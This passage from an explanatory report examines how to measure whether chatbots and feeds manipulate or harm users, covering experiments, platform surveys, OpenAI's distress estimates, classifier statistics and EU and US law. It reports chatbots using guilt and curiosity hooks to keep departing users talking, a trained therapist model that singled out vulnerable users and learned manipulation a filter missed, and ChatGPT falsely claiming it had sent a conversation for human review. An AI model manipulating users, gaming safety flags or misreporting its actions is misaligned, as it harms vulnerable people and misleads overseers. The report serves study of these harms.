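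The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and sent it a goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. If the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. If it described grabbing their arm, they stayed for 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment did not. In a second experiment, people who were promised one more thing again kept talking, and they expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who got a neutral reply.

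The standard here is the user's own wish to leave. It suits real users better than this experiment, because the researchers told participants to say goodbye whether or not they wanted to stop. Participants' later messages are better evidence of what they wanted. About three-quarters of the 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply included another statement that the person was leaving. A message like "You can't stop me" shows that the person had not changed their mind, though someone who stayed to hear one more thing may have.

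In a further experiment, people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. The clingy and coercive replies made them more inclined to leave the app and to criticise it to others. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people longest, produced no more of either reaction than a neutral goodbye did. A company that monitored only complaints could therefore miss its most effective tactic.

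### Recognising a steer and complying with it

Researchers could instead ask people whether a chatbot tried to manipulate them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) found that recognising manipulation is different from complying with it. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them and favouring certain brands. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones.

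Without any help, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%, but people did not flag manipulation or report being aware of it significantly more often. A version that also required a written response had no significant effect on compliance, though with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Flattery was especially hard to notice. People flagged it 4% of the time and complied 77% of the time.

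Participants in the study by Sabour and colleagues were similarly unsuspecting, and between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative version of the chatbot described it as helpful. An evaluator who relied on people's own reports would therefore miss much of the influence. Compliance is a better measure of influence, but it is no better than a change of belief at showing harm. For example, a hotel that a chatbot recommends for hidden reasons may still suit the traveller.

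### When minds change for the better

Shen and colleagues cite two experiments led by Thomas Costello. In one, conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In the other, language models convinced people to believe them. A measure that counts only changes of belief would treat the two as equally harmful.

Suppose an honest chatbot uses accurate facts to talk someone out of a bad decision. The designs above would score it differently.

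| Study | Standard of better and worse | Score for the honest chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | None | The same as for manipulation that changes as many minds |
| Shen and colleagues | Whether the hidden incentive is harmful | Harmful, if the accurate belief also serves that incentive |
| Sabour and colleagues | The buyer's needs and budget, or research on coping | An improvement |
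| De Freitas and colleagues | The user's wish to leave | The same as for a guilt trip, if the advice follows a goodbye and holds the user as long |

A standard for political opinions is harder to find, because people disagree about which opinions are better. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use a procedure, the deliberative poll, as the standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and state their views again. The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls, on subjects including taxes, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models, either about some of the proposals or, in the control group, about travel.

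About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said that the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by roughly one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The average changes tended to go in the same direction as those in the deliberative polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. This is some evidence that the models were influencing people much as informed discussion does, though the result would be worrying if any change counted as harm.

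The resemblance was only partial. Deliberation had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but conversations with the models did not narrow it. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that a model could produce the same average change through a very different process. The comparison uses averages, which can hide people whom a model misled. The standard also concerns how people form opinions, not what is good for them. A wealthy voter might come to support a tax increase after a fair discussion and be poorer as a result, but few people would say the discussion had harmed them.

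## Measures used in running products

A company that runs a released product can observe users for years as they spend their own money and quarrel with their friends, whereas volunteers in experiments mostly make decisions about imaginary money and quarrels. But nearly every signal the company observes can also be explained by something other than manipulation.

| Signal | What it could reveal | What else could produce it |
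|---|---|---|
| Survey after a session ("Was this time well spent?") | Regret that engagement figures hide | A bad mood |
| Survey about the past week | Upsetting experiences that break no rule | Faulty memory, or a loose idea of what counts |
| Complaints and "not interested" clicks | Unwanted content | Passing boredom with a subject |
| Night-time or escalating use | Lost sleep or weakening self-control | Shift work, a new baby, an illness |
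| Attempts to quit | Use that the person is trying to stop | A holiday or a new phone |
| Ratings | Bad answers that the user noticed | Approval of flattery, or its absence |
| Classifier flags on conversations | Crisis, dependence or manipulative replies | Fiction, jokes, questions about a relative |
| Incident reports | How a serious harm came about | Press coverage that prompts more reports |

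A change in one person's use is usually better evidence of harm than the amount of use. Two hours of video after ten at night may be normal for a nurse on late shifts, but someone who used to stop at eleven and now stops at one may be losing sleep. A housebound woman's three hours a day would exceed any simple threshold for heavy use but may do her no harm. Heavy use is associated with problems on average, as in OpenAI's trial with MIT, but the problems may come before the heavy use.

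Attempts to quit an app are a useful measure because they show what the person wants. Someone who repeatedly deletes and reinstalls an app probably wants to use it less. But a company can improve its score on this measure by making the app harder to delete.

Surveys inside a product also miss everyone who has left. Suppose 900 users rate their time on an app 8 out of 10 and another 100 rate it 2, for an average of 7.4. If half of the unhappy users quit, the average rises to 7.7, although nobody likes the app any better.

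### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

In summer 2021, Meta asked almost 240,000 Instagram users about 22 kinds of bad experience, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Each person answered questions about five of the 22, chosen at random, and 51.6% reported at least one in the past seven days. The list ranged from unwanted sexual advances to seeing too many advertisements, so the total doesn't measure harm.

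The separate answers are more useful. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reports that among users under 16, 26% had seen hostility towards someone because of their race, religion or identity in the past week, and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances. More than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026) states that 19% of young teenagers in the same survey reported unwanted nude images.

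Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", and a Meta spokesman pointed out that this survey did not define an unwanted advance. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta employee who gave the results to the US Senate, warned in his notes to the documents that the breakdown by age was unadjusted, although he considered the figures for all users accurate. Only people who reported a bad experience went on to the second part of the survey (Bejar, 2023), which can make the rates for each age group too high.

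Meta's usual measure was prevalence, the share of what people view that breaks the platform's rules, and it gave a far lower figure. Both can be right. Suppose one view in 2,000 breaks the rules and a teenager sees 2,000 posts a week. Prevalence is then 0.05%, but if the bad posts are spread at random, the chance of seeing at least one in a week is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{2000} \approx 63\%$$

Prevalence also misses experiences that break no rule, such as feeling worse about oneself after seeing a friend's holiday photos. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* reports that Bejar and a colleague said managers who had built careers on lowering prevalence resisted the survey, and that Meta denied this and said it acted on both measures.

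Neither measure isolates the effect of the recommender system. About 69% of people who reported unwanted advances said they had received them in private messages, and better feed ranking would not have stopped those. The question about feeling worse about oneself is more closely connected to the feed, as is another question on the list, about feeling a lack of control over what one sees.

Meta also surveyed a holdout group of users from whom it had withheld recent changes by some of the teams working on these problems. Users who had received the changes were less likely to report disturbing violent images, but more likely to report worries about how Instagram used their data. A holdout group lets a company estimate the effects of its changes, which it can't do if every user it surveys has received them.

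### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress among people who use ChatGPT in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

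The suicide figure for messages also covers suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two rates into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates. By September the company had more than a billion, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the 2025 rate, 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week, but that rate may no longer hold because both the chatbot and its users have changed since then.

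A weekly rate also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.15%. If different people showed signs each week and the number of users stayed constant, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%.

These figures measure distress among users, and many of those people would be in distress even without a chatbot. To estimate harm, an evaluator also needs to know how often ChatGPT responds badly and what happens to people when it does. OpenAI reported that an update had cut undesirable responses in real use by 65% for psychosis and suicide and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not give the rates, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 1,000 bad responses a week to 350, or from 100,000 to 35,000.

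The categories also leave out less dramatic problems. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an internal document that found about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that the relationship advice can inflame emotions. The user who dropped an old friend would belong in this group, but probably wouldn't fit any row of the table.

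Incident reports can explain how such harm develops. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, that the fate of the world was in his hands. Brooks gave permission for the analysis. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it falsely claimed to have sent the conversation for human review. He then wrote to customer support, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. One case can't show how common the problem is, but this one shows that a company can receive a complaint without anyone who measures harm seeing it.

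### How false alarms outnumber real cases

Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users and 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, are in crisis. A classifier detects 90% of the people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is right about 99% of users, but only 8% of the people it flags are in crisis. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a program that never flagged anyone would be right 99.9% of the time. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

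$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of people in crisis, $s$ is the share of them the classifier detects, and $f$ is the share of other people it wrongly flags. When $p$ is tiny, even a small $f$ produces most of the flags.

A company that reported the flagged share as the number in crisis would overstate it by a factor of eleven. If it knows the error rates, it can correct the figure. With $r$ as the share of users flagged,

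$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

which gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%. But the correction is fragile. If the company believes that $f$ is 0.95% when it is really 1%, the estimate rises to 0.16%. If it believes that $f$ is 1.05%, the estimate falls to 0.04%. OpenAI likewise warns that small differences in method can greatly change its figures, and it accepts some false alarms in order to catch more real cases. Its announcement doesn't include the classifiers' error rates, so outsiders can't repeat the correction.

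Human review is better at measuring false positives than missed cases. Reviewers who read 1,000 flagged accounts would find about 83 real cases, enough to estimate precision well. They would have to read about 9,900 accounts that the classifier had not flagged to find one missed case.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after someone is flagged. Showing a helpline number to 9,990 people who don't need it is a minor nuisance, but sending the police to their homes would itself cause serious harm.

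### Checking whether a proxy works

Companies often begin by comparing a classifier or a scoring model with human raters. The psychiatrists and psychologists who scored ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Whether that is good depends on how often they would agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Take 74% agreement. If each clinician approves half of the responses, chance alone gives 50%, and kappa is 0.48. If each approves 80%, chance gives 68%, and kappa is only 0.19. A value of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no better than chance.

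More raters don't necessarily help. *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. They disagreed most about the riskiest cases, such as suicidal users, because they had different clinical approaches. Some put immediate safety first, for example, while others cared more about keeping the person talking. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a 5 to a reply that immediately offers a helpline number, and another gives it a 2. A vaguer reply that gets a 4 and a 3 has the same average, though neither psychiatrist would consider it ideal. The researchers recommend reporting such disagreements and scoring each approach separately.

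Language models used as judges add their own errors. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four of them with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The models consistently gave higher scores than the experts. Their ratings were reliable for how informative a reply was, but less so for empathy and safety. If a judge overrates every version of a chatbot equally, a company can still use its scores to compare them, but not to decide whether any version is safe enough.

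Another check is whether different measures of the same thing agree. OpenAI's 2025 announcement allows a comparison of three.

| Area | Drop in bad responses in real use | Drop in an automated test | Drop according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

All the measures moved in the same direction, but the amounts differ widely. This is partly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns show comparisons with an earlier GPT-5. The automated test also uses deliberately difficult conversations, so its results are unlikely to match those from ordinary use.

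Tests with simulated users sometimes conflict with experiments on real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August system card (a company's report on a model's abilities and risks), describes long conversations between models and simulated users designed to provoke bad answers. GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's self-harm policy in 9.9% of its messages, compared with 3.3% for the previous model. The rate for emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, but only the self-harm result was statistically significant. OpenAI saw no such increase in experiments with real users, released the model, and said it would investigate the difference.

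The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or the experiments with real users may have been too small. Suppose a company tests a model on 100,000 people for a week, and 0.15% of them, or 150, discuss suicidal plans. If the model fails 1% of those people, the expected number of failures is 1.5. Tripling the failure rate raises the expected number to 4.5, an increase that researchers could easily mistake for chance.

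The most demanding check is whether a proxy predicts a later outcome. Researchers could follow 1,000 users flagged for emotional reliance and 1,000 similar users who were not flagged, and compare their sleep, friendships and mood six months later. OpenAI reported no follow-up of this kind in its 2025 announcement. Even if the flagged users fared worse, the flag might only have identified people who would have fared worse anyway. Before treating a drop in flags as a drop in harm, a company would also need experiments showing that changes which reduce flags leave people better off.

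Most of these tests concern crises. OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed experts to cover a wider range of conversations. OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes this benchmark and a section on deceiving users. The August card has no section on manipulation, so a model could score well on every test in it and still wear down a user who hesitates to buy a camera.

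### When a proxy becomes a training target

A proxy indicates harm only as long as the two are correlated, and training a system to improve the proxy can break that correlation. If a company trains a chatbot to avoid flags for emotional reliance, the number of flags may fall because the chatbot supports lonely users better, or because it says "I'm here to add to your friendships" and then keeps them talking until two in the morning.

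OpenAI uses written guides to desirable behaviour both to train its models and to track their performance. The new GPT-5's 97% score on emotional reliance therefore partly measures how well it learned the guide. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, language models grade the company's baseline safety tests. The clinicians' smaller estimate of improvement is a more independent check, although clinicians also helped OpenAI develop its approach.

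In the best-known experiment on this problem, by Williams and colleagues in 2024, a simulated therapist encouraged drug use in the 2% of users who rewarded it. The researchers gave the model background information that made some users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and others independent, so the model could learn whom to treat differently. If it behaved badly in 80% of conversations with the vulnerable 2% and never with anyone else, the overall rate would be 1.6%, and a test with no vulnerable users would find no bad behavior.

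Standard tests missed much of the problem. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved scores on the safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but in some settings the trained model learned subtler manipulation that the filtering model did not detect.

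Six months later, a related problem appeared in a real product when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. But OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour, so this doesn't confirm that a commercial model would single out vulnerable people. Sharma and colleagues later found that Claude users gave above-average approval to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which suggests that optimising for user ratings is still risky.

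Tests have improved since 2024. In August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 simulated users, many of them designed as difficult cases. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users, so evaluators can look for behaviour aimed at one kind of person, but they will find it only if the 157 users include that kind of person.

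A company can also keep some measures, such as an independent survey of users, out of training. If the number of flags falls but the survey results don't improve, the model has probably learned to avoid being flagged.

### Outside researchers' access to data

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Carroll and colleagues point out that studying a live recommender system usually requires the owner's permission, and that owners seldom give it because the findings might damage their reputation. Mosseri said Meta generally does not share survey results. The public knows about the 2021 Instagram survey because Bejar gave documents to the Senate and lawsuits revealed more.

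Researchers can study a product without the company's help by asking users to donate their data, as Brooks did, or to install browser extensions. Both methods can show exactly what a person saw. But people who donate a chat history may have had an unusually bad experience, and a donated history doesn't show what the same person would have seen in another version of the product.

Transluce instead negotiated access to anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also let it compare the model versions that developers use with the apps that most people use. Transluce published its transcripts, a dataset on real use and a template of its legal agreements, so others can examine the results and the conditions attached to them. But GPT-4o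 and other older models had disappeared from the apps, so Transluce could no longer test them as most people had experienced them. Investigators who get access a year after an incident may have the same problem.

Outside researchers can answer many questions without reading private conversations. To estimate prevalence, they need the number of flags, the classifier's error rates and the results for different groups of users. To find out whether a feature caused harm, they need the same figures for a comparison group. A company could also run the researchers' code on its own computers and release only the totals, though someone independent would have to confirm that it used the right data.

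### A plan for the camera case

Suppose the company whose chatbot sold the camera wants to know whether the chatbot is harming people. It recruits 40,000 adults who talk to the chatbot most nights and agree to join a trial of two versions. Half of them, chosen at random, keep the current version. The other half get a version that still discusses products and friends, but does not return to a purchase after the user hesitates or encourage anyone to drop a friend. The trial lasts two months, with a follow-up after six months.

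At the start, participants write down a spending plan and name the people they want to stay close to. They also say what, if anything, they would like to want more or less. The researchers then measure each kind of harm separately.

| Kind of harm | Measure | Baseline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process harm | Times per user that the chatbot renews a sales pitch or runs down a friend | The revised version | Human raters read random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations |
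| Interests: money | Unplanned purchases over 500 euros, and missed bills | The revised version | Bank records from volunteers |
| Interests: friendship | Weekly contact with the people named at the start | The revised version, adjusted for earlier contact | Reports from friends who agree to answer |
| Preferences | Purchases that break the user's own spending plan | The plan, and how often users of the revised version break theirs | A real offer to refund the purchase |
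| Changed preferences | New tastes that the user had not wanted at the start | Answers from before the trial, and changes under the revised version | The same questions again at six months |
| Autonomy | Decisions that users disown after seeing how the chatbot influenced them | Users of the revised version who see a similar explanation | A second interview a month later, when any annoyance has faded |

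Suppose 3.0% of people using the current version make a large unplanned purchase, compared with 2.4% of those using the revised version. With 20,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16 percentage points, so the 0.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap means the current version led to at least 120 extra purchases among its 20,000 users. By Kallus's limits, between 120 and 600 of these users bought something but would not have with the revised version. The higher figure would mean the pressure also put some people off purchases they would otherwise have made.

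The company should decide in advance to examine vulnerable users separately. If 2% of participants are very lonely, each group of 20,000 has about 400 of them, which is enough to detect a rise from 8% to 20% in the share who make large unplanned purchases. The same rise would add only 0.24 percentage points to the rate for the whole group, which the researchers could miss.

None of the results should feed into the chatbot's training rewards during the trial. An outside team should hold the survey answers, plan the analysis before seeing the data, and have the power to stop the trial if people in either group start missing rent payments.

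The researchers shouldn't combine the six measures into one score, because the differences between them help explain what went wrong. If the revised version uses far less pressure but people buy just as many cameras, the pressure was a process harm that didn't cost them money. If purchases fall but people still lose touch with their friends, the cause may be the hours they spend talking to the chatbot, and removing the sales pitch won't restore those friendships.

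## When harm is significant, and how harms add up

Suppose the trial in the camera case shows that the chatbot led 120 of 20,000 users to make a large purchase they had not planned. A regulator who accepts this result still has to decide whether the harm is serious enough to act on. Laws set different thresholds for serious harm, so the same result can show a breach of one law but not another.

### Significant harm in the EU's AI Act

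Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under two conditions. First, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means impairing people's ability to make an informed decision so that they do something they would not otherwise have done. Second, this must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic position, such as extreme poverty. Its conditions are similar, but it does not require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

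The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) offers an interpretation, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one. It lists the main types of harm as physical, psychological, and financial or economic. Lost autonomy is not among them. It matters only to the condition about distorted behaviour, so the prohibition does not cover someone whose judgement was impaired by a chatbot but who suffered no other harm.

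The Commission suggests several factors for judging whether harm is significant. The table applies them to the two running cases.

| Factor | User who watched until midnight | User who bought the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Tiredness the next day | A month's pay and an old friend |
| Context and accumulation | Trivial once, but not if it happens most nights | Worse for someone already in debt or with few other friends |
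| Scale and intensity | Perhaps millions of similar evenings | At least 120 extra purchases among 20,000 users |
| Vulnerability | Greater if the user is 14 | Greater if the user has a mental disability |
| Duration and reversibility | A few good nights may repair it | The user can resell the camera at a loss, but the friend may not come back |

One late night of watching videos would hardly count as significant harm, because brief and reversible effects count for less unless they happen often. A year of late nights might be significant, but the regulator would also have to show that the app kept the user watching through manipulation rather than just by choosing good videos. In the camera case, the friendship may matter more than the money, since long-lasting or irreversible harm is typically significant.

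If the chatbot exploited the camera buyer's loneliness, Article 5(1)(b) would not apply. The Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation, though being over-indebted can be. Exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a), which requires the regulator to show impaired decision-making.

The prohibition applies without proof that the provider meant to manipulate anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise without resting or drinking water, and whose provider has not taken appropriate precautions. Because intent is not required, the prohibition suits systems that learn to manipulate users from their ratings. Providers are not responsible for harm they could not reasonably foresee, such as depression caused by events elsewhere in a user's life.

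In another example, which closely resembles the case of the smoker, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, which causes them some stress and discomfort. The European Commission does not regard this as significant harm, because the long-term health benefit outweighs it. A benefit can therefore offset a harm to the same person. The example doesn't show whether benefits to some users can offset harm to others, which a defender of debt chatbot B would have to argue.

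National authorities have been able to enforce these prohibitions since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, published in early 2026, found that no authority had yet announced any enforcement. It describes a scattered system in which Ireland, for example, planned to divide responsibility for the prohibited practices among its central bank, workplace commission, media regulator and data-protection authority. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also banned "nudification" apps, which concerns a different kind of harm.

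### Risks to well-being under the Digital Services Act

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act instead require online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. A regulator can therefore act if a company assessed these risks badly or did too little about them, even without identifying a particular user who was harmed.

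The Commission used this test three times in 2026, each time in a preliminary finding that the company could contest. The first concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on TikTok. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it, and its time-management tools did not seem to work because users could easily dismiss them. The Commission made similar criticisms of Meta in July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

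The third finding, in November, concerned "rabbit holes" in TikTok's For You feed. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* warns that this can harm mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, cites two Amnesty International studies that documented how the feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty also heard from young people and bereaved parents. This is good evidence of what the feed recommends and how serious the results can be, but it doesn't show how many children would have been better off with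 another feed.

TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The company could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis of the finding against Meta is contestable and that the decision makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic move.

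### Consumer law in the EU and the United States

European consumer law does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision", such as buying something, that they would not otherwise have taken. An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, and even accurate information can mislead because of how the trader presents it.

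In law, the average consumer is a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This standard is awkward to apply to a chatbot that adapts to each user, because it would miss manipulation that affects only, say, the most gullible 2%. When authorities apply the AI Act, the European Commission lets them consider specific individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised.

In November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive. It would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, and that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). Treating continued use as a transactional decision would help the midnight user, who spent no money but kept watching. The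 proposal would also prohibit any trader from running an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act defines an unfair practice as one that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the Commission explained that substantial injury usually involves money or risks to health and safety, and that emotional impact is not ordinarily enough. Lost time can also count. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court included the time and trouble it took people to recover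 their money.

The four tests disagree about both users.

| Test | Watched until midnight | Bought the camera and dropped a friend |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Unlikely for one evening, possible for a year of lost sleep | Possible, if the chatbot's methods were manipulative and the losses count as significant |
| Digital Services Act | Relevant as part of a pattern on a very large platform | Relevant only if the chatbot belongs to a large enough platform or search engine |
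| EU consumer law | Possible, if the design and not the videos kept the user watching | Possible for the purchase, but dropping a friend is not a transactional decision |
| US unfairness test | Unlikely, since the user could have closed the app | Possible for the money if the pressure was hard to avoid, unlikely for the friend |

The US test depends most on a view of autonomy in judging what a consumer can reasonably avoid. Anyone is free to close an app, but a person with a self-control problem may not manage to, and a person who doesn't notice the manipulation has no reason to try.

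### Severity thresholds for AI developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the risk that a model could help someone distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Developers set their own measurable levels of risk and decide which levels are acceptable. They must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to a person's mental or physical health.

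Google DeepMind's threshold, which King describes as exploratory, likewise concerns what a model could do. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour through conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. King's announcement gives no number of people or size of loss that would make harm severe.

These thresholds suit the risk of a model that could swing an election or run a vast fraud. A chatbot that costs 120 people a month's pay each wouldn't reach them. A developer could therefore stay far below its own threshold for manipulation and still break consumer law.

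### Slight losses to many people

The European Commission treats scale as one factor in whether harm is significant, but writes that effects on individuals should be "always material and significant in each case". Under that reading, an app that makes ten million people each lose five minutes of sleep doesn't cause significant harm, however large the total. By contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission's 1980 statement allows a small harm to a large number of people to count as substantial. In 2023 the agency finalised an order requiring Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, to pay $245 million over confusing buttons that led players to make unwanted purchases, many of them small.

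European consumer policy also adds up small losses. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act estimates the proposed rules could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. Spread evenly over the EU's roughly 450 million residents, that is about €30 each, but the total would be the same if a million people lost €13,700 each and nobody else lost anything.

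Philosophers disagree about whether enough slight losses can outweigh a grave one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines Jones, trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should not wait for the match to end, no matter how many people are watching. Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough slight losses can outweigh a grave one. He points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet few people think a government must impose one, even if it would make each driver's journey only slightly longer.

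Each driver accepts a small risk in exchange for their own convenience, whereas Jones gets nothing from the match. Chatbot users are more like the drivers if nobody can tell in advance whom the chatbot will harm, and more like Jones if the company can identify the people at risk, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do. A company in that position can't defend the harm by pointing out that the average user faces only a small risk.

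Slight losses can also add up for one person. Suppose ten apps each reduce a user's sleep by six minutes a night. No single app does noticeable damage, but the user loses an hour. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases each victim's pain imperceptibly, and he argued that they all act wrongly because of what they do together. A regulator could make a similar argument under the Commission's factor of cumulative effects, but would still have to decide how much of the hour to attribute to each app.

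### Three ways to rank two systems

Which of two products looks worse can depend on the summary measure. Suppose that, without either product, 980,000 of a million people would rate their life satisfaction at 7 out of 10, and the other 20,000, who are lonely, would rate it at 4. Feed A lowers everyone's rating by 0.1. Chatbot B lowers the lonely users' ratings from 4 to 1 and affects no one else.

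An evaluator could compare the average loss, or count the people who lose at least one point. A third option is to give more weight to losses that fall on people who are already badly off, an approach that philosophers call prioritarianism. One simple way to do so is to add up

$$P = \sum_i \left(\sqrt{w_i}-\sqrt{w_i'}\right)$$

where $w_i$ is person $i$'s rating without the product and $w_i'$ is their rating with it. Under this formula, falling from 4 to 1 counts as much as falling from 9 to 4.

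| Product | Average loss | Share losing at least one point | Priority-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.10 | 0% | 19,090 |
| Chatbot B | 0.06 | 2% | 20,000 |
| Chatbot B, if it instead lowered 20,000 happier users from 7 to 4 | 0.06 | 2% | 12,915 |

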